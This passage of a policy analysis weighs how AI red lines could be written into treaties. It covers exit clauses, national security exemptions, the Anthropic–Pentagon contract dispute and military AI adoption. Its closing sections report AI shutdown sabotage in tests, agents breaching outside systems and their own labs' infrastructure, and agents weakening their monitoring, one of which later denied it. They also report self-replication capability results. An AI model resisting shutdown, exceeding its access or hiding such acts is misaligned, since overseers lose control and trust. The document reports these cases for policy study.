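Still, research on treaties in general favours penalties over promises. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a review that they and colleagues published in PNAS in 2022. The reviewers collected 224 studies of the effects of treaties between more than two countries, put the results on a common scale, and pooled the 82 better studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly had no measurable effect, and a few seemed to do harm.

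Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that looked promising, for example through financial sanctions or expelling a country from the treaty's bodies. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

That finding is awkward for the AI campaign, which asks for oversight and independent verification as well as enforcement. But the result is a correlation, and governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Oversight in a human rights treaty also usually means a committee that reads governments' reports, rather than inspectors who visit data centres. And the effect of a preventive ban is hard to measure, because there is no earlier use of the weapon to compare with. The review is a good reason to doubt a red line without penalties, but a weaker reason to think inspections pointless, since members cannot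 punish a breach they never discover.

The review's one finding in favour of small groups is that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because texts are gradually watered down when many countries must agree. They call the pattern suggestive, and it fits what happened in Geneva.

#### Controlling the inputs

Some countries without frontier companies make things those companies need. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory that goes with them. If these countries joined a treaty and refused to supply anyone who broke it, they could in theory stop frontier training anywhere.

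The United States has used control of inputs such as chips more than any other state. Its export controls have limited China's access to chips, and the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own controls under American pressure. Both governments depend on the United States for their defence and would be very unlikely to use such controls against it. Taiwan, a major chip producer, cannot join most UN treaties. Control of inputs would therefore strengthen a treaty that included the United States against a country that stayed out, but would add little to a treaty that the United States had not joined.

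#### Stigma

Companies are more exposed to disapproval than armies because their customers, investors and employees can leave. American staff could press their employer to respect a treaty that their government had rejected. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped production in 2016, partly because the political climate had made export approvals hard to get.

Stigma also needs something people can see. Photographs of children injured by mines did a great deal to build support for the mine treaty, but recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company's data centres, and the first outsiders to notice might be its competitors. The public could more easily condemn a violation of a ban on self-replication or on models that help make weapons, at least after an incident.

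#### Joining later

Outsiders sometimes join a treaty late, as China and France did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. A government that changed its mind after a disaster could join quickly if the text were already finished, and Chesterman thinks major changes in international institutions generally require a crisis. But none of the six big outsiders has joined the mine treaty in almost thirty years, and few people who worry about AI think there is that much time. A government that joined late would also probably want to reopen terms it had not helped to write.

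Drafters could try to bring in the United States and China by having the treaty take effect only after both ratify it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has a similar clause, which requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of them, including China, Russia and the United States, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, so the treaty has never entered into force. Such a clause would reassure countries that fear being bound by limits their rivals have not accepted. But it would also give the United States and China the veto that the willing states had left the CCW to escape.

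### Getting out again

A government that doubts its rivals will cooperate has a second reason to care about who joins: it may one day want to leave. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot withdraw from an agreement that has no exit clause unless all the parties consent. A fundamental change of circumstances can justify leaving, but the conditions are strict. Finke suggests that the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might meet those conditions. Most agreements on dangerous technology avoid the question by including an exit clause, and their history is mixed.

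| Agreement | Terms for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Allowed after "extraordinary events" | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months' notice | Nobody left, but Russia's president later admitted a violation |
| New START, on nuclear missiles, 2010 | Ten years, with up to five more | Russia suspended its participation; the treaty has expired |
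| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | One year's notice, after three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | Twelve months' notice, with no exit during a war | Nobody left |

The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly continuing to make biological weapons, so a treaty can fail even if few states leave it. An AI agreement could fail in the same way. In the scenario Finke examines, members have no technical means of halting each other's training, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

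Finke's agreement would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and he assumes that the NATO countries and China sign it. The agreement could end because it had achieved its purpose or because a member wanted to leave before then. Finke looks for terms that make the first more likely. In order of importance, the terms should reflect whether the danger has passed, leave governments enough freedom, be easy to verify, and have worked before.

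Each way of ending the limits has drawbacks. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Members could lift the limits after a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident, and a calm period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them. A council of experts could decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent the council's power.

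This is why Finke would leave the conditions to a new organisation, which would have five years to propose them. The conditions would have to cover runaway AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the restrictions by two years or let them end.

Finke's plan would change the effect of a veto. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single state can block a prohibition. Under Finke's plan, the prohibition would already be in force, and no state could end it for five years by refusing to agree. After that, reluctant states could block an extension, because it would need agreement too. Finke suggests that members could name in advance a smaller group whose consent would be enough. Choosing that group would probably be the hardest part of the negotiation.

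The four-month notice for withdrawal is short but not unusual. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, 28% had a notice period of four months or less. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI, because withdrawals from other treaties have caused so many disputes. For example, the United States and several other governments still do not accept that North Korea lawfully left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

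A cap on computing power needs terms for ending it because computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. Finke thinks limits on dangerous abilities themselves, such as autonomous self-replication, might not need such terms, though drafters would first have to define those abilities in a way developers could not evade. A ban on unauthorised self-replication could then be permanent, while the limit campaigners want on recursive self-improvement would still need terms for ending it.

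## How national security exemptions limit a prohibition

A national security exemption takes military, defence or intelligence activities out of the scope of a treaty or law. It lets a government remain in a treaty and do what the treaty prohibits, often in secret, whereas a government that withdraws has to tell the other members. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both contain such an exemption, and governments will probably want one in any treaty on AI red lines.

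### Article 2(3) of the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies no matter who does the work, so it covers a private contractor that writes software for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. It removes the Act's bans as well as its conditions. For example, the Act prohibits a city council from scoring residents on their social behaviour, but it does not stop a security service from doing so on national security grounds.

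The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes must meet the civilian rules, and the Act applies when police use a military system to solve ordinary crimes. But an army's use of a commercial system for military purposes stays outside the Act. If a defence ministry uses a general-purpose model this way, the developer keeps its duties while the ministry has none. A model built only for the ministry would probably fall outside the Act entirely.

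The AI Act does not define national security, so the government that claims the exclusion initially decides whether it applies. The EU's Court of Justice can disagree. In 2020, in a case about French and Belgian rules that required telecoms companies to store customer data, it held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The court relied partly on the fact that private companies had to store the data. The Act's drafters may have had this ruling in mind when they made the exclusion apply regardless of who carries out the activity. But a court can only correct a claim if somebody knows about it and challenges it.

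Negotiators accepted the clause mainly because the EU has little power over national security, which its founding treaty makes the sole responsibility of each member state. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. National governments added defence and national security in their joint position of December 2022. The European Parliament had wanted the narrower exclusion but gave way in the final deal a year later. According to the preamble, another reason for the exclusion is that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

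The exclusion has survived attempts to amend the Act. The Commission's proposed changes of November 2025 mostly postponed the duties on high-risk systems and left Article 2(3) unchanged. Constantin (September 2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, still described the Act as excluding defence entirely.

### Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention

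The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI does not cover matters of national defence, because the Council's 1949 statute excludes defence from its work. The exemption for national security is optional. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that it conducts them in line with international law, including human rights law, and respects its democratic institutions. A government could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services.

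This clause is wider than the EU's, because an activity only has to be "related to" protecting national security and may also have civilian purposes. Article 3 also leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion could cover much of recursive self-improvement, which would take place largely before release.

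Each party decides whether an activity qualifies for the exemption, and no body under the convention can overrule it. Council of Europe members are still answerable to the European Court of Human Rights, which has ruled on secret surveillance many times. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, which helped write the convention but are not members.

Eleven states outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, and their presence explains much of the security clause. Schwab and colleagues count five from Latin America and describe the rest as high-income OECD members, with none from Africa or from South, Southeast or mainland East Asia. The United States was among the governments that wanted a broad security exemption and looser duties for private companies. It signed the convention on the opening day, 5 September 2024, as did the EU, Britain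 and Israel. But the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

### The exemption applied to each red line

A treaty on AI red lines could copy either clause. The convention's wording would leave these gaps:

| Red line | What the exemption would leave out | What would still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Military and intelligence cyber agents that spread on their own | The ban on companies, and other countries' laws on hacking |
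| Help with biological weapons | Classified defensive research, and the models trained for it | The Biological Weapons Convention |
| Systems that nobody can shut down | Military systems built to keep working when an enemy cuts their communications | Humanitarian law, in armed conflict |
| Recursive self-improvement | Government laboratories, and perhaps their contractors | The ban on commercial research |
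| Autonomous weapons | Nearly everything except police and private use | Humanitarian law |
| Mass surveillance | Intelligence services | Human rights law, where a court can enforce it |

In the last two rows, the exemption covers the people the red line is mainly about. The Global Call for AI Red Lines describes a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring as already adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. That ban is part of a non-binding recommendation, and a binding version that exempted the intelligence services would cover less government activity than the recommendation does.

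Self-replication is a harder case, because most of those who might break the rule are companies, which the exemption would not cover. But militaries have a reason to want programs that copy themselves. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It had to spread on its own because the plant's control computers were not connected to the internet. It also spread to around 100,000 computers elsewhere, most of which had nothing to do with the target. An AI agent built for such a mission could do more than a fixed program if it escaped, and exempting its launch would not protect the computers it reached.

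An exemption would also make the ban on companies harder to enforce, because an unauthorised copy of an AI system on a stranger's computer would not necessarily be evidence of a breach. The copy could come from a company's accident or a government's operation, and the government could decline to tell investigators which.

On paper, an exemption might do the least harm to a red line on biological weapons. Defensive researchers need to know how someone might alter a pathogen to evade a vaccine, and a model that helps them would also help an attacker. If a treaty exempted their work, the Biological Weapons Convention would still forbid their government to make a weapon. The exemption would remove only the duties specific to AI, such as testing the model and protecting its weights. But theft would matter most for a model trained on classified data about pathogens.

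The choice between the two clauses would matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement, because the leading American developers already work for the military. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, cites records of Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept sued to obtain. If research only had to be "related to" national security, a government could exempt much of a company's internal work by commissioning part of it. A test of exclusive purpose would be harder to meet, because the same research also improves commercial products, but it would still exempt a separate government project.

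A secret AI self-improvement project allowed under a national security exemption might be enough to defeat the agreement. The United States and China would accept limits on self-improvement largely to be sure that the other was not racing ahead. If the treaty allowed both to continue in secret, neither could be sure of that.

### How the biological and chemical weapons conventions manage without one

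The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions base their bans on purpose, and neither has a general national security exemption. Both permit protective work, such as testing gas masks and vaccines, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also permits military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel. An army is therefore bound in the same way as a company, and cannot exempt all its work with nerve agent by calling it a security matter.

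The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states protect secrets during inspections, but not use secrecy to excuse prohibited conduct. A member that produces the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes must do so mainly at one small declared facility, may never hold more than a tonne of them in total, and must admit inspectors. If another member suspects cheating, it can demand an inspection of any site. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens, an arrangement called managed access.

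The bans on biological and chemical weapons still have gaps. In 2001 American journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. The government called the work defensive, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors who could have settled the question. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. This restores part of the national security exemption that the treaty left out. Other members could still treat a refusal as a breach, whereas a government that relied on an exemption in the treaty itself would not be in breach.

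An AI treaty could use the same design. The two-tier rule on self-replication already allows tests under conditions, and drafters could apply those conditions to military laboratories. An army could test a replicating agent to learn how to stop one, if it declared the laboratory and let inspectors see a log of the copies but not the contents of the experiment. Limits on quantity would be less useful than they are for chemicals, since a single escaped copy may be able to make more.

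Governments might not agree to a prohibition without a national security exemption. The United States had decided that biological weapons were of little military use and given them up before states concluded the biological convention, but few generals see AI that way.

### Why Geneva had no exemption to offer

A treaty on autonomous weapons that exempted the military would exempt almost everything it was meant to cover, so governments that wanted to protect their armed forces from restrictions had to do so openly. Some opposed any binding rule, and others weakened the text with phrases such as "when necessary" and "where feasible". China's definition of an unacceptable weapon is so narrow that it leaves militaries about as free as an exemption would.

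The same governments can be much more agreeable in AI diplomacy. A state that would never accept limits on its cyber command could sign a ban on AI self-replication that has a security exemption, and campaigners would count it as a supporter. The number of signatures would therefore be a weaker measure of agreement than the votes in Geneva. Security exemptions also account for some of the apparent advantage that AI red lines have over weapons rules, because the red lines apply mainly to companies in peacetime only if the actors that are hardest to regulate are left out.

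Chesterman observes that much of the discussion of civilian, military and advanced AI takes place in different communities. This makes it easy for each community to assume that another is dealing with a problem. The AI Act's negotiators left lethal force to international law, and in November 2026 the parties to the CCW put off negotiating any such law.

### What an exemption buys

The best evidence that an exemption wins signatures is the Council of Europe convention on AI. The United States signed it, although the country rarely joins binding treaties on technology and had little to gain from this one. Two years later, the United States would not endorse even a non-binding plan on military AI. The change of president probably explains more of that difference than the exemption does. The exemption also could not have been a concession to secure China's participation, since China did not take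 part in the negotiations.

There are reasonable arguments for accepting a national security exemption. Companies do most frontier training, so a treaty that bound them in their commercial work would cover a large part of the danger. Governments might accept military limits later, once they had inspectors and some experience. An exemption would also do little to weaken red lines such as those on children's safety or on AI that poses as a human, because the harm comes from services that millions of people use.

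The case for an exemption fails when a single system could do the damage regardless of who owns it. An escaped military agent is no safer than an escaped commercial one, and it may be more dangerous because it was designed to attack. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have the most reason to build such systems and face the least outside scrutiny. For self-replication and recursive self-improvement, drafters would do better to bind everyone and exempt from disclosure only the information that a state must keep secret, although fewer states would sign at first.

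### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Without a treaty, some limits on military AI come from companies' contracts. In 2026 the United States government and one of its suppliers fought over two of these limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the agencies asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

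In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If the company refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

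#### What each side argued

Anthropic's main argument, which Amodei made to officials, was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. The company also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

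The department objected that a private company would have a veto over military operations. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use, but the episode raised the fear that Anthropic might one day disable its software. As Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a company may decline the government's business, but if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system, commanders cannot be certain what capabilities they have.

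That concern is reasonable. A tool is less useful if a commander has to telephone its supplier during an attack. It is also odd for the limits on a country's armed forces to depend on which company won the contract. But these are reasons to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easy, and the government went much further than that.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

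Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. The rulings went opposite ways:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law about sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers manipulation by "any person" |
| Must the company have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
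| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Advance notice | The government had to give it | The government could give notice afterwards |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and the wider bans | The exclusion from the department's supply chain stands |

The appeals court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had shown that it could not alter a model once the department was running it. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk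 Label* reports that one judge called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. On the majority's reasoning, almost any AI company could be a supply chain risk once the department stopped trusting it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deception and subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

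On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it, since the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government's appeal against an earlier order in the California case was also open in October.

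#### What the limits achieved

Neither court ruled on whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. The California judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim but accepted that the department is free to choose its suppliers. The department had already begun turning to others. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other companies had never raised the concerns it did, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Constantin reported that by September the department had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

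Anthropic's refusal therefore stopped the military from using Claude for two purposes, but the military could still pursue both without it. The government also showed that it could make refusing expensive. Technology companies decide what to build, but Chesterman's point that states retain formidable powers over them applies here.

European law would not have protected the limits either, although Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not have taken this shape in Europe. Article 2(3) of the AI Act would leave both disputed uses to the member state, and a model made only for security agencies, such as Claude Gov, would probably fall outside the Act.

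A security exemption also matters more when a contract permits "all lawful uses", because the law is then the only limit. No American statute bans autonomous weapons outright, and the Pentagon's directive on human judgement in the use of force is a policy that a Secretary can rewrite. If the United States had joined a treaty on AI red lines with an exemption like the convention's, both disputed uses would have remained as lawful as before. Under a treaty that bound its armed forces, "all lawful uses" would have excluded whatever the treaty prohibited, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to refuse the department's wording.

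## Whether the time for a preventive ban is running out

American forces kept using Claude after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic on 27 February 2026. Hiebert cites reports that within hours they relied on it in operations in Iran to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate possible battles. Defence agencies had used Claude only since 2024, yet the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it.

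Campaigners for preventive bans worry about this kind of dependence. They argue that a ban is easiest before anyone has adopted a technology and gets harder with each year of use. If they are right, the best time to ban autonomous weapons may have passed while states were talking in Geneva, and the campaign for AI red lines may have even less time.

### Why adoption makes a ban harder

An army that adopts a weapon writes it into its official doctrine on how to fight, trains units to use it, and plans budgets around it for years ahead. A ban then leaves a gap in its defences that the army has to fill some other way. The United States, for example, wanted an exception for Korea in the mine treaty because its plans for defending the peninsula relied on mines.

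Companies also gain a stake as they hire engineers, raise money and lobby for the next contract. Hiebert observes that Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon helped start-ups that are trying to put AI models directly into weapons. OpenAI says its own contract prevents such use by keeping its models in the cloud.

Drafters also have to decide how to treat systems already in service. They usually exempt these systems, and the exemptions shape the rule. Ship defences, for example, are a large part of why the weapons campaign moved from a total ban to two tiers.

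Adoption also changes what each state gives up under a ban. If nobody has a weapon, every state gives up roughly the same thing. Once one state has it, that state must give up its lead, and its rivals must trust it to do so. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that 1,386 employees of the AI companies have now signed, describes this intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* asks whether governments and companies can agree on limits before commercial and national security pressures make slowing down too difficult.

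### Why an early ban is hard to write

The British scholar David Collingridge described the opposite difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing course has become slow and expensive.

An early rule can fail by covering only the methods its drafters imagine, as happened with poison gas. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry chlorine to the French lines. They had fired no projectile, so Germany could say it had kept the promise.

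The same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. By 1907, when governments considered renewing the ban, aircraft had begun to look useful, and France, Germany and Russia did not accept it. This seems to support the closing-window argument, though the ban was temporary because the delegates did not know what aircraft would become, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

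The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by their intended use and had no category for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and legislators had to add a category for them.

A preventive ban works only if people can define the danger before they depend on the technology that causes it. The blinding-laser protocol met that condition because a laser's purpose was visible in its design. Whether autonomous weapons and the AI red lines still meet it depends on how far adoption has gone.

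### What armies have already used

News reports often use "AI weapon" for three things. In an autonomous attack, the weapon selects the target. With terminal guidance, a pilot selects the target and software steers the drone over the final stretch to it, usually because jamming has cut the radio link. In AI-assisted targeting, software suggests targets and people decide whether to strike. Only the first involves an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and it is by far the hardest to confirm.

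| Where and when | What the reports describe | Who selected the target |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, programmed to attack without a data link | Possibly the weapon |
| Ukraine, 2023 | Ukrainian Saker Scout drones, which their maker said had struck without an operator on a small scale | The weapon, if the maker is right |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Russian V2U drones, which Ukrainian military intelligence said could find and choose targets | The weapon, if Ukraine is right |
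| Ukraine, since about 2024 | Many drones on both sides with terminal guidance | The pilot |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Israeli software that marked people as suspected militants | Officers, often after a brief check |
| Iran, 2026 | Claude, in a system for planning operations | Military staff |

The Libyan case comes from a UN panel of experts, which wrote in 2021 that the drones had a "fire, forget and find" capability. The panel did not document a specific strike in which a drone chose its own victim. The two Ukrainian claims come from a company with a product to sell and a government describing its enemy's weapon. No independent source has confirmed them, though they may well be true.

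Evidence of AI-assisted targeting is much stronger. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers sometimes spent about twenty seconds approving a name. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. On either account a person approved the strike, so neither tier of a treaty on autonomous weapons would apply, even though twenty seconds allows very little human judgement.

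Armed drones have spread fast in Sudan's war, but there is no proof that they are autonomous. The army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, have fought since April 2023, both using drones from abroad. In May 2025 drones struck Port Sudan, then the army's seat of government, for several days. In September a drone strike on a mosque in El Fasher killed more than seventy people. Investigators have mostly described remotely piloted drones or drones that flew to set coordinates. These attacks are good evidence that long-range strikes have become cheap, but weak evidence that machines are choosing targets.

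A lack of confirmed cases doesn't mean that autonomous attacks are rare. A drone's wreck seldom shows which mode the drone was in, and the army that launched it has no reason to say. The public will probably learn of widespread use some time after it begins.

#### Procurement

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones of all kinds its factories made that year. Under a Pentagon contract, the company Auterion then agreed to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits in 2025. Demand is high because, by Bondar's figures, autonomous navigation in the final approach raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

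The larger powers are buying too, though more slowly than they announce. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but it had received only hundreds by the deadline. Its budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered officials to remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI and envisioned AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", according to Hiebert. Hiebert also cites Georgetown University researchers who read thousands of the Chinese military's procurement requests since 2022. They found prototypes of AI that can pilot unmanned combat vehicles and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. Armies usually write doctrine and budgets at the prototype stage, before they build stockpiles.

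A ban on all autonomous weapons was never preventive, because navies had automatic defences decades before the campaign for one began. A ban on weapons that target people would still come before any major army has openly fielded them in large numbers. But terminal guidance is bringing armies close to that point, because a drone that can lock on to a soldier its pilot has chosen already has most of the software it needs to choose one itself.

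Adoption also doesn't fully explain why governments have become less willing to accept limits. The change of president was probably a major reason for the American retreat from voluntary plans on military AI, and Russia opposed a treaty long before its army used AI-guided drones in Ukraine.

Nuclear launch may be the best remaining military case for a preventive ban. No government has said that it lets AI decide to launch, and the American and Chinese presidents have agreed that people should decide. A conference of Nobel laureates and other experts went further in July 2026. Its Rome Declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems (Clarke 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). A treaty against only "reckless" integration would leave much integration legal, perhaps because armed forces already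 use software to detect incoming missiles.

### How close AI is to each red line

An AI red line can be preventive only if companies have not yet built what it would prohibit, and whether they have differs from one red line to another.

#### Self-replication

In March 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested had copied themselves when told to. Their tests left out much of what makes replication hard in practice, such as gaining access to a computer that somebody else controls. A month later the UK AI Security Institute published a broader set of tests, RepliBench, which covers twenty groups of skills needed for replication. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well in fifteen of them. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that kept running. In December 2025 the institute reported that success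 rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%.

These results measure what a model can do on request, in a test environment. They don't show that a model would try to copy itself unprompted, or that it would get past a well-defended company's security. They are also at least a year old, and current models are much better at long computing tasks.

The Global Call's example of a red line would prohibit developing systems "capable of replicating" without authorisation. In early 2024 that might have been a preventive ban. Now it would arguably cover systems that companies already sell, so drafters would have to exempt those systems or order companies to withdraw them. A ban on unauthorised replication itself, where a copy runs on someone else's computer, would still be preventive in the useful sense that no company depends on such copies for its business.

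#### Biological weapons

AI companies' assessments of their own models changed quickly in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with some scientific training make biological weapons. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent. Neither company said it had proof of such help, but both acted because their tests no longer gave them enough reassurance.

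Government and academic studies give a more mixed picture. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task if they had an AI model as well as the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Both studies can be right, since writing a good plan is different from carrying it out.

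The models in both studies are now old. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers help with new kinds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

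A treaty could adopt thresholds like these, so negotiators have a better starting point than they did in 2023. But companies sell these skills to drug makers and universities, among other customers, and a ban on models having them gets more expensive as those customers come to rely on them. Safeguards on what a model will answer are cheaper, and several companies have already built them. This red line will probably become a set of conditions rather than a ban.

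#### Loss of control

The shutdown tests of 2025 were artificial but attracted a lot of attention. In May, Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, set models a series of simple problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Sceptics could reply that the model was only trying to finish its task. In 2026, however, agents crossed boundaries in real systems:

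| When | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| July | Agents compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure | OpenAI paused training for two weeks |
| Disclosed from July to September | Claude models broke into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests | Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned |
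| Disclosed in October | OpenAI agents in two cases treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work | OpenAI had no satisfying explanation |

The magazine Information Age reported the Medicare case, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The companies disclosed the other cases themselves. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's assessment found that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had not tried to hide what they did. One of the OpenAI agents that weakened its monitoring later denied doing so.

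People could still stop the agents in all of these incidents, so the incidents were closer to near misses in aviation than to a full loss of control. But they resolve part of Collingridge's difficulty. In 2023 drafters had to imagine how an agent might escape supervision, but in 2026 they can read several accounts of what agents did, including the instructions the agents misread.

#### Recursive self-improvement

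Time for a preventive ban is running out fastest for recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI said its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, The Next Web reports. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handled much of that work.

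People still do the work that matters most for the red line. They set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up a model. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning to agents.

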